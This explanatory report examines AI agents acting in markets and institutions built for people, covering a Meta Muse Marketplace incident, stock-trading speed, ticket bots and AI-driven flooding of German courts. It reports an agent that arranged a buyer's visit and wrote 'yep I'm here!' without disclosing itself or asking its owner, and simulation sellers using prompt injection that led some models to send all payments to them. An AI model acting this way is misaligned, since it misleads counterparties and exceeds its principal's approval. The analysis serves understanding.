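# AI agents acting in environments and institutions built for human participants

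## What changes when AI agents enter places built for people?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions in the world, such as sending messages or making purchases, towards a goal someone has set. A chatbot can help draft an email, whereas an agent can receive a colleague's message, work out what its user might want to say and send the reply itself (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*). Agents do much of this work through websites, inboxes and order forms that people also use and that were mostly designed for people. Some of the resulting problems come from agents' mistakes, and others come from rules written without agents in mind.

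In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a consumer technology reviewer in Toronto, was selling a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace, Meta's classified ads service, and let Muse, Meta's new personal agent, handle the inquiries. Sellers have good reason to want this help, because buyers ask whether the item is still available, how low the price will go and whether the seller can hold it. Kinchlow (2026) writes in *Meta AI Shares Seller’s Address* that these messages can turn a simple sale into "a part-time job".

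Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026) relays the Guardian's reconstruction of what happened next. A buyer named Usman asked about the keyboard and got an immediate yes. After a price was agreed, he received an address. He went there that evening with his family, sent a message from outside the building, and got the reply "yep I'm here!" Nobody came out. He gave up after 20 minutes and received an apology an hour later. Robb, whom Usman thought he had been messaging the whole time, was away and knew nothing about the buyer, the price or the visit.

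Robb was the agent's principal, meaning the person or organisation an agent acts for. Usman was the counterparty, meaning the person, organisation or agent on the other side of a deal or exchange. Marketplace has become a mixed population, a group in which people and AI agents take part under the same rules. The agent share is the fraction of participants that are agents.

EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) reports that Robb had entered his building's address as the pickup location and chosen "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages. He expected Muse to ask again before it accepted an offer or arranged a visit, and learned afterwards that the permission covered a reply template containing the address. David Singleton, a Meta executive, said the company's review found "no breach of privacy controls". Robb says Meta intends to make the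 prompt clearer. One incident can't show how often this happens, but it does show that an agent can stay within its permissions and still cause a family to make a wasted trip. A friend minding Robb's messages would have told him, without being asked, that someone was coming.

### What institutions assume about their users

Markets depend on property and contract law, registers, and private organizations that track who has cheated whom. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes these arrangements as "built by and for human agents". *Beyond the Sum* (Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino, 2025) makes a similar point about software, where reaction times, screens and security checks all assume a human user. Their examples, and the Toronto sale, suggest that agents break five assumptions.

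People take seconds at best to answer a message and days to answer a letter, and many procedures rely on this delay to give everyone a chance to notice and object. Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino estimate that people in markets take minutes to days to make a decision, while agents respond in milliseconds. This creates a speed asymmetry, a difference in reaction time large enough that one side can act before the other can respond. The slower side is not always the counterparty. Robb first wrote to Usman himself 24 hours after the exchange, long after the agent had closed the deal, given out the address and apologised.

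Friction is the effort, time or money a procedure requires of its user, which limits how many people use it. If an appeal against a parking fine takes an hour to write, most drivers who appeal will think they have a case, though some who have one will not bother. An agent can write the appeal in a minute. This may lead to flooding, a rise in the number or complexity of requests, made easy by AI, that strains the recipient, whether a government office or a man selling a keyboard. A buyer's agent could send an offer to every keyboard seller in the city with almost no effort or expense for the buyer, but each seller without an agent would still have to read it.

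Consultations, product reviews and waiting lists count each entry as one person. Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino list perfect copying and instant creation among the features that set agents apart from people, and they see both as economic advantages. In a consultation, the same features let one principal appear to be many people. Conversely, thousands of principals can rely on copies of one agent that all make the same mistake. Hadfield and Koh warn that such errors do not cancel out the way individuals' scattered errors tend to. If many sellers had granted the permission that Robb granted, a flaw in one template would have affected all their sales.

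Institutions also expect newcomers to know how to behave, or to learn soon. A norm is a shared, often unwritten expectation about proper conduct in a setting, and people resent or punish those who break it. On Marketplace, a seller who writes "I'm here" to someone standing outside is expected to open the door. The site doesn't need a rule for this, because a person who broke the norm would get an angry message and feel ashamed, or at least get a bad rating. An agent can know a lot about manners in general and still miss what people expect in a particular exchange, and the angry message may go to the agent while its principal hears nothing. Hadfield and Koh treat this as an open design problem. People leave gaps in their agreements and fill them with shared norms, and an agent that takes part in such agreements would need a similar ability.

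Anyone who responds predictably can also be exploited, because others can use a known weakness to gain at their expense. Robb told the Guardian that Muse had accepted lowball offers without seeking his approval. A buyer who discovered that an agent reliably accepted such offers could open low every time and tell other buyers to do the same. An agent could also exploit people, for instance by pressing a complaint against a small shop because small shops usually refund rather than argue.

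The last assumption is that someone with a name can answer for every act. Hadfield and Koh point out that states had to create this accountability, even though it feels natural. The Qin dynasty imposed surnames so that it could tax and conscript people. Athens let only registered citizens own land or go to court over a contract. Today a firm must register with a state before it can sue or be sued in that state's courts. This is part of why others are willing to sign contracts with it, but AI agents have no such register.

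Hadfield and Koh consider two ways to supply one. The law could tie each agent to an identified person or company that is responsible for everything it does. Or it could treat agents somewhat like corporations, with assets in their own name that a court can seize. The second would need a system of ownership that does not exist. The first looks simpler but conflicts with established law, since few legal regimes make people pay for acts they could neither foresee nor prevent, and ordinary agency law limits a principal's liability to what the agent had actual or apparent authority to do. Robb says he did not foresee the visit and Meta says its controls held, which leaves the cost of the trip with Usman, who had no say in any of the settings.

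Usman did not know that an AI agent was involved. Disclosure means telling people that they are dealing with an AI agent and whom it acts for. A first line such as "I am an AI agent answering for Matt" would have given Usman a reason to check that a person would be home.

### What agents do at the end of 2026

Ortutay reports that, according to Meta, Muse can send email, book travel, open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate for its user. Other agents telephone businesses to ask about prices or make bookings. In Project Deal, an experiment at Anthropic, agents haggled over employees' belongings. Bryan (2025) notes in *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon* that programmers were already using agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code for production work in October 2025.

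The best figures are for shopping, because payment and fraud-prevention companies see the orders. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) counts purchases that agents completed themselves on the sites of merchants that use Forter's fraud checks. Between November 26 and 30, 2026, these orders were at 197 times their level in the 2025 peak season. They averaged $218, compared with $98 for direct purchases. Muse placed 53% of agent orders in the week to November 29, less than three months after its launch.

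A multiple of 197 measures how fast something grows, but not how big it is. Stripe, a payment processor whose digital wallet connects AI assistants to bank accounts, recorded $20 million in agent orders from Black Friday to Cyber Monday, according to New York Times reporting cited in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026). Stripe handled $40 billion in payments of all kinds over the same shopping days in 2025. Agents' share was roughly 0.05%, though the two figures come from different years.

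Larger figures in circulation don't measure purchases made by agents. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that AI traffic to US retail sites rose 91% on Cyber Monday, but this counts people who clicked a link in an AI service and then shopped for themselves. NPR's *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (2026) cites a National Retail Federation finding that 59% of consumers planned to use AI for the holiday weekend, which covers any kind of help. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, gives survey figures showing that more adults had used AI for at least one shopping task (54%) than trusted it to handle transactions for them (23%).

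Comparable public counts of agents telephoning, negotiating, filing forms or contributing code are hard to find. Muse had 3 million downloads by late September, according to a Guardian figure reported by Bot Mutiny, but downloads do not measure what people use the agent for. The share of activity carried out by agents is therefore unknown in most channels. In retail payments, it was still tiny at the end of November but growing very fast.

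### Why the transition is a problem of its own

Agent shopping moved towards web pages built for people in the autumn of 2026, at least on the network of one company, Forter, and among the agents it recognises. ChatGPT and Google's agent buy through commerce protocols, under which the shop gives the agent a checkout meant for software. Muse, Grok and several others use the shop's ordinary pages, where they browse, add items to the cart, fill in the address and pay. In Forter's data, the share of agent orders placed through these ordinary pages rose from 15% in the week of September 7 to 80% in the week of November 23. Muse's arrival seems to explain much of the shift.

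Shops built for human visitors suit AI agents poorly. Marketplace's *AI agents that shop for you are changing how retail advertising works* (2026) observes that advertising aimed at people sways agents less. Bot filters are a worse problem. Forter warns merchants that an agent using a shop's site looks like the automation that these filters are meant to block, so a blanket filter turns away paying customers, while fraud rings use the same tools as legitimate agents. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and a method called Web Bot Auth let an agent prove its identity with every request, which helps shops that check for such proof. They don't help someone like Usman, reading a chat window in which a message from Muse looked like a message from Robb.

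These conditions could change. If agents dealt mostly with other agents, both sides could work equally fast and confirm meetings in a fixed format, and the rules could specify who pays when a meeting falls through. For now, the rules are designed for people, most counterparties are people, and few channels have a way to distinguish people from agents. The human counterparty, who did not choose to deal with an agent, tends to spend extra time and attention making up for the mismatch.

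### Whether cheaper transactions help

Hadfield and Koh expect agents to cut transaction costs substantially by comparing prices and researching products for their principals. But they worry that an agent's choices will differ somewhat from the ones its principal would have made, because nobody can write down everything they want. If prices stay fixed, the principal ends up with a worse basket of goods. If many agents err, their purchases can also distort prices, so that prices no longer reflect what is scarce and what people value.

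This wider distortion disappears under two conditions: each consumer must be too small to move prices, and the agents' mistakes must be independent of one another and average out to zero. Standard statistics shows how much hangs on independence. If each of *n* agents makes an error with variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the average error is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*).

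When ρ, the correlation between shoppers' errors, is zero, the error averages out across a large enough crowd, but when ρ is 0.2, a fifth of the variance remains however many shoppers join. ρ is not zero when the shoppers are copies of one model or agents that share a bias towards one marketplace.

Easier search can also disappoint because agents represent people imperfectly. An earlier draft of the chapter discusses a model by Liang (2025) in which imperfect AI "clones" of people search an unlimited pool for a match, such as a partner. Hadfield and Koh report that when people differ along enough dimensions, a person does better by meeting just two candidates face to face. They also ask whether everyone's agents searching at once would cause enough congestion to cancel out the savings. In bargaining, each person has a motive to choose an agent less eager to settle than they are, and if both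 sides do so, deals that would have suited both can fail.

Others expect people mostly to gain. Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino, of the company Fewsats, see the human-centred design of digital services chiefly as an obstacle and argue that markets with agents could be far more efficient. Bryan, an economist commenting on Hadfield and Koh's chapter, thinks the potential benefits are immense and asks why they will be slow to arrive. He considers explaining a task to an agent and getting it to try easier than predicting how it will fare among other agents and people, getting it the information and help it needs from them, and persuading partners, customers and regulators to let it act at all. Similarly, a farmer in 1885 might have foreseen electric light in the kitchen and a car for the trip to market, but the larger gains came from tractors and water pumps, which had to wait for mechanics,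 grain silos, bigger farms and a rural grid.

The two camps overlap more than this suggests. Hadfield and Koh cite work in which agents' mistaken purchases push prices down far enough to leave consumers better off. Bryan asks who will sign a 20,000-page contract that no human can understand, and how anyone can tell that an agent represents the party it acts for. None of them has data from a mixed market, and they reason instead from models and history. Whether removing a friction helps probably depends on the friction, because some are pure waste and others serve a purpose that nobody wrote down. On Marketplace, a single "Allow Always" removed the wasted effort of telling a ninth buyer that the keyboard was still available, but it also removed a pause worth keeping, in which the seller could decide whether a stranger should learn where he lives.

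## What happens when agents act faster than people can respond?

Stock exchanges have allowed computer programs to trade for decades, so they have the longest record of what happens when fast and slow participants share a market. By 2019, firms whose programs trade in fractions of a second accounted for more than half of transactions at major exchanges, according to Aldrich and López Vargas in *Experiments in High-Frequency Trading* (2019). Only some lessons from finance apply to agents that sell keyboards or book dentist appointments.

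### How an order goes stale

Most exchanges run a continuous market. Anyone can post an offer to buy or sell at a stated price, and the exchange handles messages one at a time, in the order they arrive. An offer stands until someone accepts it or its owner withdraws it. If news changes what the item is worth before the owner can react, the offer becomes a stale order, which still commits its owner to trade at the outdated price.

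Suppose Anna offers to sell a share at 101 when it is worth about 100. News then raises its value to 120. An agent can read the news and send an order in 0.1 seconds, while Anna needs 1 second to react and withdraw her offer. The agent buys the share at 101 before she can withdraw, leaving her 19 worse off than if she had reacted in time. The news was public, so the agent's only advantage was speed.

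A faster connection would not fully protect a trader whose offer is stale, meaning its price is out of date. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) describes an argument by the economists Budish, Cramton and Shim in which *N* traders all react at the same speed. One tries to withdraw her stale offer while the other *N* − 1 try to accept it. Chance decides which message the exchange processes first, so the owner loses with probability (*N* − 1)/*N*, or nine times out of ten with ten traders. Professional traders who post offers charge for this risk by selling at slightly higher prices and buying at slightly lower ones, and ordinary investors pay the difference.

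The race for speed also wastes money. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) describes it as a prisoner's dilemma in which each firm must pay to avoid losing to the others, but none is ahead once they have all paid.

Prices for second-hand goods can go out of date too. If a manufacturer discontinues a camera lens, used copies still listed at the old price become bargains, and an agent that scans listings all day can buy them before the sellers hear the news and raise their prices.

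### People trading beside algorithms

In a laboratory market, the experimenter sets what each share is worth to each trader and how fast the programs run, and can therefore measure who gains from speed. The programs in these experiments followed fixed rules and could not read a message or change their plan, so they were much simpler participants than Muse.

Cartlidge and Cliff, in *Evidencing the “Robot Phase Transition” in Human-agent Experimental Financial Markets*, put six students and six trading robots in each market. Each student was matched with a robot that received the same orders to fill at the same times. The robots paused for 10, 5, 1 or 0.1 seconds between actions, depending on the market. If people and robots traded with each other as readily as among themselves, half of all trades would be between two people or two robots.

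| Robot's sleep between actions | Trades between like and like | Robots' profit advantage over students |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 47.5% | 0.4% |
| 5 seconds | 53.5% | 1.8% |
| 1 second | 54.2% | 1.4% |
| 0.1 seconds | 58.5% | 1.8% |

Only the markets with the fastest robots differed reliably from 50%. An earlier analysis of real share prices, by Johnson and colleagues, had suggested that people abruptly drop out of trading altogether below a certain timescale. In the markets with students and robots, the change was gradual. The students also lost little from it, since prices settled within about 1% of their theoretical level and traders earned about 98% of the profit available to them.

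The experiment was small, with five or six usable markets at each speed. New orders and trades also triggered the robots, so a "10-second" robot could act well before 10 seconds had passed. Cartlidge and Cliff call their evidence tentative, and they report that a bug in the robots' code had affected earlier published results from the same trading system.

Corgnet, DeSantis and Siemroth (2023), in *Algorithmic Trading, Price Efficiency and Welfare*, tested stale orders directly, with 220 people and 600 markets of 100 seconds each. In each market, eight traders exchanged shares with a basic value of either 20 or 80, and a public announcement partway through revealed which. Five traders valued every share at 10 more than the other three did, so each share the three sold to the five created a gain of 10. The largest trader was a person in some markets and an algorithm in others.

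One algorithm always displayed an offer to buy and an offer to sell, both close to the share's current value. Markets with this algorithm achieved 60% of the possible gains from trade, compared with 35% when all the traders were human. The algorithm kept almost all of the increase, and the average person earned about as much as in the all-human markets.

The other algorithm posted no offers. It accepted any offer that would earn it a profit, and it checked them all the instant the news came out. If someone had offered to buy at 50 and the news cut the share's value to 20, the algorithm sold to them at 50. It added about 2.5 trades per market in the second after the news, nearly all against stale orders. Total gains did not change significantly, but people's payoffs fell by 2%.

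The 2% loss looks misleadingly small because payoffs include the cash and shares that traders started with. The seven people in each market together lost about 86 units, while all the trading in a market could create at most 200. The algorithm that exploited stale orders earned 49% more than the one that posted offers, so a firm seeking the higher profit would choose the one that hurts people.

Participants with low scores on a short reasoning test earned more with an algorithm in the market than without one, probably because prices were closer to the true value and there were fewer chances to make costly mistakes. High scorers earned less. Participants also learned not to leave old offers open, and the burst of trades after the news shrank in later rounds.

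Whether slowing robots down helps people seems to depend on the market. Corgnet and colleagues cite an experiment by Peng and co-authors in which people could earn more alongside slow robots than alongside fast ones. But speed can also hurt the robots. If all the sellers are robots, one that reprices every second can undercut its own last offer before any human buyer has responded, and buyers who wait get the goods cheaply.

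### Trading in batches

Budish, Cramton and Shim propose replacing the continuous market with frequent batch auctions. The exchange collects orders for a fixed interval and then matches them all at once, at a single price. An order gains no advantage by arriving earlier within the interval.

Suppose batches close every 10 seconds in Anna's market. The agent's order arrives 0.1 seconds after the news and her withdrawal arrives after 1 second. She is exposed only if a batch closes between those two moments, a window of 0.9 seconds. News can come at any point in the 10-second cycle, so this happens 9% of the time, whereas in the continuous market it happened every time. More generally, if the person needs *h* seconds, the agent needs *a* seconds and a batch lasts *T* seconds, the chance of exposure is

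(*h* − *a*)/*T*,

as long as *T* is at least as long as the gap between them. A one-second batch would leave Anna exposed 90% of the time. A batch of a tenth of a second might settle a race between machines, but it would do nothing for her.

Batches also help in the unlucky 9% of cases if more than one agent wants the share. Two agents that would each pay up to 120 have to outbid each other, so the price ends up near 120 even though Anna asked for only 101. If only one agent wants the share, it still gets a bargain.

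Aldrich and López Vargas compared the two designs in a laboratory. Participants chose whether to post offers, hunt for stale ones or stay out, and could pay for a faster connection. Software carried out their choices in milliseconds. With batches, fewer participants hunted for stale offers or paid for speed, and trading cost less. However, the laboratory market copied the theoretical model behind the proposal, which favored batches. Everyone also had software acting for them, so the experiment didn't test what happens to someone in Anna's position.

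Taiwan's stock exchange provides evidence from real trading, though it switched away from batches rather than to them. It matched orders in five-second batches until March 23, 2020, when it moved to continuous trading. Indriawan and colleagues compared the 100 largest Taiwanese companies with Korean ones and found that losses rose substantially for those who posted offers. Trading costs rose for the busiest shares and stayed about the same for quieter ones. Trading volume also rose, which increases revenue for an exchange that charges by volume and may help explain why so few exchanges use batches.

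Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) reaches the opposite conclusion about costs. It compares Taiwan with Hong Kong and finds that continuous trading narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices. The trading firm has a commercial interest in the question, but its objection has some basis, because the switch came at the start of the pandemic and the result may depend on which exchange serves as the comparison. Aldridge also cites a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues, which found that shares in small and mid-sized companies became easier to trade and more accurately priced after the switch. But faster traders captured more of the gains, and individual investors in smaller companies lost more. The effect on costs is therefore disputed, but there is decent evidence that continuous trading favoured faster traders.

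The main argument against batches is delay. A trader waits half an interval on average, and no new price can form in the meantime. Delay matters much less for a used keyboard than for shares whose prices move every second, because the keyboard's seller loses almost nothing by collecting offers for an hour before picking one. Aldridge also reports a finding by the European Securities and Markets Authority that 99.9% of orders in Europe's periodic auctions took their prices from elsewhere, so those auctions did little to discover what shares were worth.

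### Speed bumps and halts

A speed bump is a short, deliberate delay in processing orders. IEX, an American exchange, holds every incoming order for 350 microseconds. An equal delay for everyone would not help Anna, because the agent's order would still arrive 0.9 seconds before her withdrawal. The delay works at IEX because the exchange itself can update the prices of certain waiting orders before an incoming order reaches them.

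A delay that applies to accepting offers but not to withdrawing them would help Anna. If the delay were one second, the agent's order would take effect after 1.1 seconds and her withdrawal after 1 second. Corgnet and colleagues cite an experiment by Khapko and Zoican in which delaying everyone except the programs that post offers could discourage spending on speed. But such a delay makes posted prices less reliable, because a seller can back out after a buyer has accepted. People already complain about Facebook Marketplace sellers who do this.

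Trading halts are meant for a different danger, in which programs react to one another too fast for anyone to step in. In the flash crash of May 6, 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes and then recovered most of the loss in about half an hour. US regulators traced the start to a program that was selling 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, for a large fund. The program was set to make up 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed firms bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the program sell even faster. Aldridge, summarising later research, writes that high-frequency traders amplified the crash but did not trigger it.

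A person selling by hand would probably have noticed the price and stopped. Instead, an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to climb. Some buyers apparently returned during the pause, though it is hard to know from one episode how much it contributed to the recovery.

Halts can also make a fall worse, because traders who expect one have a reason to sell before it starts. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The rule closed the market on two of its first four trading days, the second time within half an hour of opening, and regulators suspended the rule that week. A halt also needs someone who can see the whole market, as an exchange can when it tracks a share price. Thousands of private chats between buyers'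 and sellers' agents produce no single number to track.

### Agents that read and write

Language-model agents are far slower than trading programs. In *Four Bridges* (2026), a game that tests whether models deceive one another, the fastest model, GPT-5.6 Terra, took a median of 2.4 seconds per turn and got a median of 13 turns per game. The slowest, Grok 4.6, took 8.7 seconds and got 4 turns. Across models, however, speed was only weakly related to results. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a study of AI help in a bargaining game with 60-second turns, the assistant took an average of 10.55 seconds to respond. The researchers rejected a slightly better model because it took more than 40 seconds.

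Anna could press a button faster than any of these. But outside finance, most of what agents do is read a message, work out an answer and write it. That takes a person minutes even when they start immediately, and people rarely do. Robb, the keyboard seller, took 24 hours. An agent's advantage over someone like him is mostly that it is always paying attention.

Results from fixed-rule programs may not apply to these agents in other respects either. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) repeated a classic market experiment using language models as traders and found that prices settled at the competitive level less reliably than they do with human traders. This problem did not occur with the robots in Cartlidge and Cliff's markets.

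The most detailed study of speed among language-model agents is *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), which simulates a market where some agents buy for customers and others sell for restaurants or contractors. If a customer wants crispy flautas at a place with outdoor seating and live music, the buying agent searches, asks businesses about prices and amenities, receives proposals and pays for one. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

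When the simulation gave agents the three best-matching businesses for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still when the search returned a longer list. Going from 3 results to 100 reduced customers' gains by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

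Part of the explanation may be that agents tended to accept the first proposal they received. They chose it 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of business, and rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of responding first at 10 to 30 times. The most balanced result came from GPT-4.1 hiring contractors, where it chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. Position in the search results mattered much less, and the leading models chose about equally often among three identical businesses in a list. When agents have more businesses to contact, an unsuitable one is more likely to reply first.

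Every seller in the simulation was an agent, so it did not measure what happens to human sellers, but its results suggest they would do badly. If a plumber answers inquiries within 20 minutes and her two competitors have agents that answer in 5 seconds, her quote will always come third. At GPT-4.1's rates she would get about 13 jobs in 100, compared with 33 if order made no difference. With most of the other models she would get almost none, even if she were cheaper and better. These rates also assume that the buying agent waits for her quote.

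This would also pressure sellers to stop supervising their own agents. If the plumber's agent checks with her before it sends a quote, the quote will be late, so the easiest way to win work is to give the agent the kind of standing permission that Robb gave Muse. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people should keep control of high-stakes transactions, but checking takes time, and a late quote loses the sale. *Choose Your Agent* describes a milder version of this problem in its bargaining game, and suggests that waiting for the assistant during a 60-second turn pushed people to act by hand without its advice.

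These were 2025 models, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully. Tests from 2026 give mixed results, though they vary an option's position in a list, not its arrival time. In *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026), 28 models chose between hotels. Five small models picked the first hotel listed at least 88% of the time, while the other 23 responded to the hotels' features. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) still finds a strong bias towards the first option among AI shoppers. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) finds that models favour early options more as the list grows, and that stronger models recover only slightly.

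The plumber's problem may have a simple remedy. Her customer could tell the agent to collect quotes until six o'clock and then compare them, as in a batch auction. This works only if the agent follows the instruction and doesn't favour the quote that arrived first.

Bansal and colleagues also tested whether sellers could win by lying. Some businesses put invented awards, fake customer reviews, or false warnings of food poisoning at other restaurants in their descriptions. Others used prompt injection, hiding instructions to the buying agent in the description. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of this. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly did too, although the more aggressive injections had some effect on Gemini. GPT-4o and two smaller open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, often sent all their payments to the business that had planted the instructions. The fake awards and reviews also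 worked on the two open models. A person might fall for a fake award too, but someone who takes an evening to decide has time to look it up.

### Tickets and appointments

First come, first served seems fair when arriving early takes everyone about the same effort. Suppose a concert has 1,000 tickets, with a limit of four per buyer, and people need about a minute to choose seats and enter their card details. If 250 programs can each buy four tickets in two seconds, they can take every ticket before any person completes a purchase.

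The US Congress responded to ticket bots with the Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act of 2016. It forbids bypassing the technical controls that a ticket seller uses to enforce purchase limits or keep its queue in order, and reselling tickets that the reseller knew or should have known were obtained this way. It covers public events at venues that hold more than 200 people. The first enforcement cases did not come until January 2021, against three New York ticket brokers. They agreed to penalties of about $31 million but had to pay only about $3.7 million because they could not afford the rest.

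The Act doesn't ban automation or speed as such. If a fan's personal agent buys two tickets, stays within the limit and defeats no security check, it probably hasn't broken the Act. An agent that solves a puzzle meant to keep software out runs a greater legal risk. But even if every honest customer's agent complied, fans without one would still find the tickets gone, which is a different problem from the professional reselling that lawmakers had in mind.

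Appointments are more vulnerable in one respect, because people cancel at unpredictable times. Suppose several agents each check a clinic's booking page every 10 seconds. Any slot that opens will be taken within 10 seconds. A patient who looks at the page 20 times a day, at random moments, has roughly a 0.2% chance of seeing it. Before the agents arrived, the same slot might have stayed open for hours.

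The clinic could collect requests for an hour and then draw one at random, or give the slot to whoever needs it most. Either way, submitting a request earlier within the hour gives no advantage. Aldridge cites a theoretical result by Leshno that serving people in random order can work better than first come, first served even when nobody has a speed advantage. A draw gives people a reason to enter many times, so the clinic would need to check that each entry belongs to a different person.

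### Messages that answer themselves

People rely on the pace of email and chat, even though neither has an official queue. Suppose three colleagues need to arrange a meeting, and two of them have agents. The agents exchange six messages in a minute and settle on Tuesday at nine. The third colleague expects to be asked about the time, but when she opens her inbox at lunch, it has already been decided. She can still object, but now she has to ask two people to change their plans.

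Silence also counts as an answer to many letters. A landlord might write that he will send a builder round on Thursday unless the tenant objects. When people wrote both sides of such an exchange, the sender usually had a rough idea of how long the other person needed to reply. An agent that gets replies from other agents in seconds could easily set a deadline too short for any person to meet.

A platform could let agents answer questions immediately but hold any binding step for as long as a person typically needs to notice it. The calculation is the same as in Anna's market, but in hours instead of seconds. The hold protects only people who check their messages before it ends. A one-hour hold on pickups would help a seller who checks his phone over lunch, but it would not have helped Robb, who was away until the next day. Usman's family would have avoided the trip only if Muse could not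 book a visit until Robb had confirmed it.

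## What happens when agents make it cheap to apply, complain or submit?

Holding back binding steps gives people time to respond but does not reduce the number of messages they have to read. Courts, benefits offices and academic conferences cannot choose how many people write to them, and most have to consider everything they receive. Until recently, the work of writing a decent application kept the numbers down.

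### Who files when filing gets cheaper

In the simplest model, a person files when the benefit they expect exceeds the cost of filing, counting time and effort as well as money. Suppose 10,000 people are eligible for a refund from a public office, and their expected benefits range evenly from £0 to £200. If filing costs *c* pounds, the number of cases is

10,000 × (1 − *c*/200).

If filing costs people £90 because they have to study the rules and write a long letter, 5,500 of them file. If an agent cuts the cost to £5, 9,750 do, which is 3,750 too many for an office that can handle 6,000 cases. A £75 fee would raise the total cost to £80 and reduce the number of filings to 6,000.

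Some of the 3,750 people deterred by the fee have real claims. People file only if their expected benefit, the amount at stake multiplied by the chance of getting it, is more than £75. A woman who is certain to win £70 therefore does not file, while a man with a 45% chance of winning £200 does. The long letter also deterred people with real claims, and it wasted £495,000 worth of people's effort, whereas the fee would raise £450,000 that could pay for more staff. But a person without £75 to spare can't pay the fee, even if she could have found an afternoon to write a letter.

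Another assumption in the model is that filing takes everyone the same effort. A retired solicitor might write the letter in 20 minutes, while someone who struggles with official English might never finish it. An agent helps the struggling writer far more, so the newcomers will include people with large, solid claims that they could not previously put into words, as well as people with weak ones.

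### Eighty-four surges in public services

In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) searched 12 countries for signs of flooding. A language model with web search suggested 2,288 services that might be affected, across 13 areas such as benefits, tax and freedom of information. Language models then gathered evidence on most of these, and a person checked each case before it entered the dataset.

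To be included, a service had to pass three tests. There had to be a plausible way for AI to make requests to it easier to produce. Official statements or other good sources had to show a matching change in the requests. And the government, or a reputable outside source such as an established newspaper or a legal journal, had to have publicly linked that change to AI. Only 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions passed, and the third test ruled out the most candidates. Officials pointed to AI in 58 cases, and only outside sources did in the other 26. Courts and legal services were the largest group, with 19 cases.

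The number of requests rose in 60% of the cases, requests became longer or more complex in 90%, and both happened in 50%. Some submissions to German social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages, a problem that a limit on the number of requests would not address.

In 87% of the cases, AI contributed text that took little effort to produce, and in almost all of them people handled the rest of the process themselves. Schmitz and colleagues count chatbots that can search the web as agents, so much of what they call "agentic flooding" is people pasting a chatbot's text into an email or a web form. They found no clear sign yet of software working through government websites on its own. Such software may be harder to notice, because a form completed by an agent looks like any other, while a long letter full of legal citations stands out. If agents also find the right form, attach the documents and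 follow up, filing will take even less effort.

The dataset can't show how much of any surge AI caused. It contains only cases where someone blamed AI, and overworked officials may blame AI for a rise that has other causes, such as the economy or a change in policy. Only 25 of the 84 cases have figures over time, and some of the increases began before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The search also missed any service whose officials never mentioned AI in public, so the count of 84 is a poor guide to how common flooding is. Still, it is hard to explain why officials in so many countries would independently make the same mistake. Schmitz and colleagues describe the strain so far as moderate.

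### German social courts

Germany's social courts decide disputes about pensions, health insurance and benefits, and people who claim benefits pay no court fees. *Die hessische Sozialgerichtsbarkeit 2025/2026* (Hessisches Landessozialgericht, 2026), the annual report of the social appeals court in the state of Hesse, shows that Hesse's lower social courts received 20,330 new cases in 2025, 19% more than in 2024. In the first quarter of 2026 they received 6,138, up 46% from a year earlier. According to the report, AI-written briefs are much longer and often fail to address what the person wants.

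These increases start from a low base. The same courts received 23,289 cases in 2016 and 27,879 in 2018. Billing disputes between hospitals and health insurers inflated the 2018 figure, according to VdK (2026), a German welfare association, but 2025 also had fewer cases than 2016 or 2017. If the early 2026 pace lasted all year, Hesse would receive about 24,600 cases, more than in either of those years. The pattern is similar in North Rhine-Westphalia, where Justiz NRW's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Klagen vor den Sozialgerichten* (2026) records a 9.3% rise in claims in 2025, to 66,308, still below the 80,052 in 2016.

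The Hesse courts mostly kept up in 2025. With the same 82 judges' posts as the year before, they closed almost 8% more cases, and the backlog grew by less than 2%. Ordinary claims took 20.7 months on average, up from 20, while urgent applications took 1.2 months, down from 1.5. However, urgent applications, which judges can't postpone, rose from 15% of new cases in 2025 to 23% in early 2026.

It is unclear how much of this is due to AI. Sozialgericht Duisburg's *Pressebericht 2025* (2026) attributes a jump in urgent applications at the Duisburg court largely to claimants' use of AI. In Hesse, the appeals court's president also points to the rising cost of living and to benefit reforms. Cases about basic income support for jobseekers rose 42% there, while accident insurance cases did not rise. If easier writing were the only cause, both would probably have risen. In a reply published by the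 Bundestag, the federal parliament, the German government said it had no concrete findings of a current rise in AI-written briefs.

### Americans who sue without a lawyer

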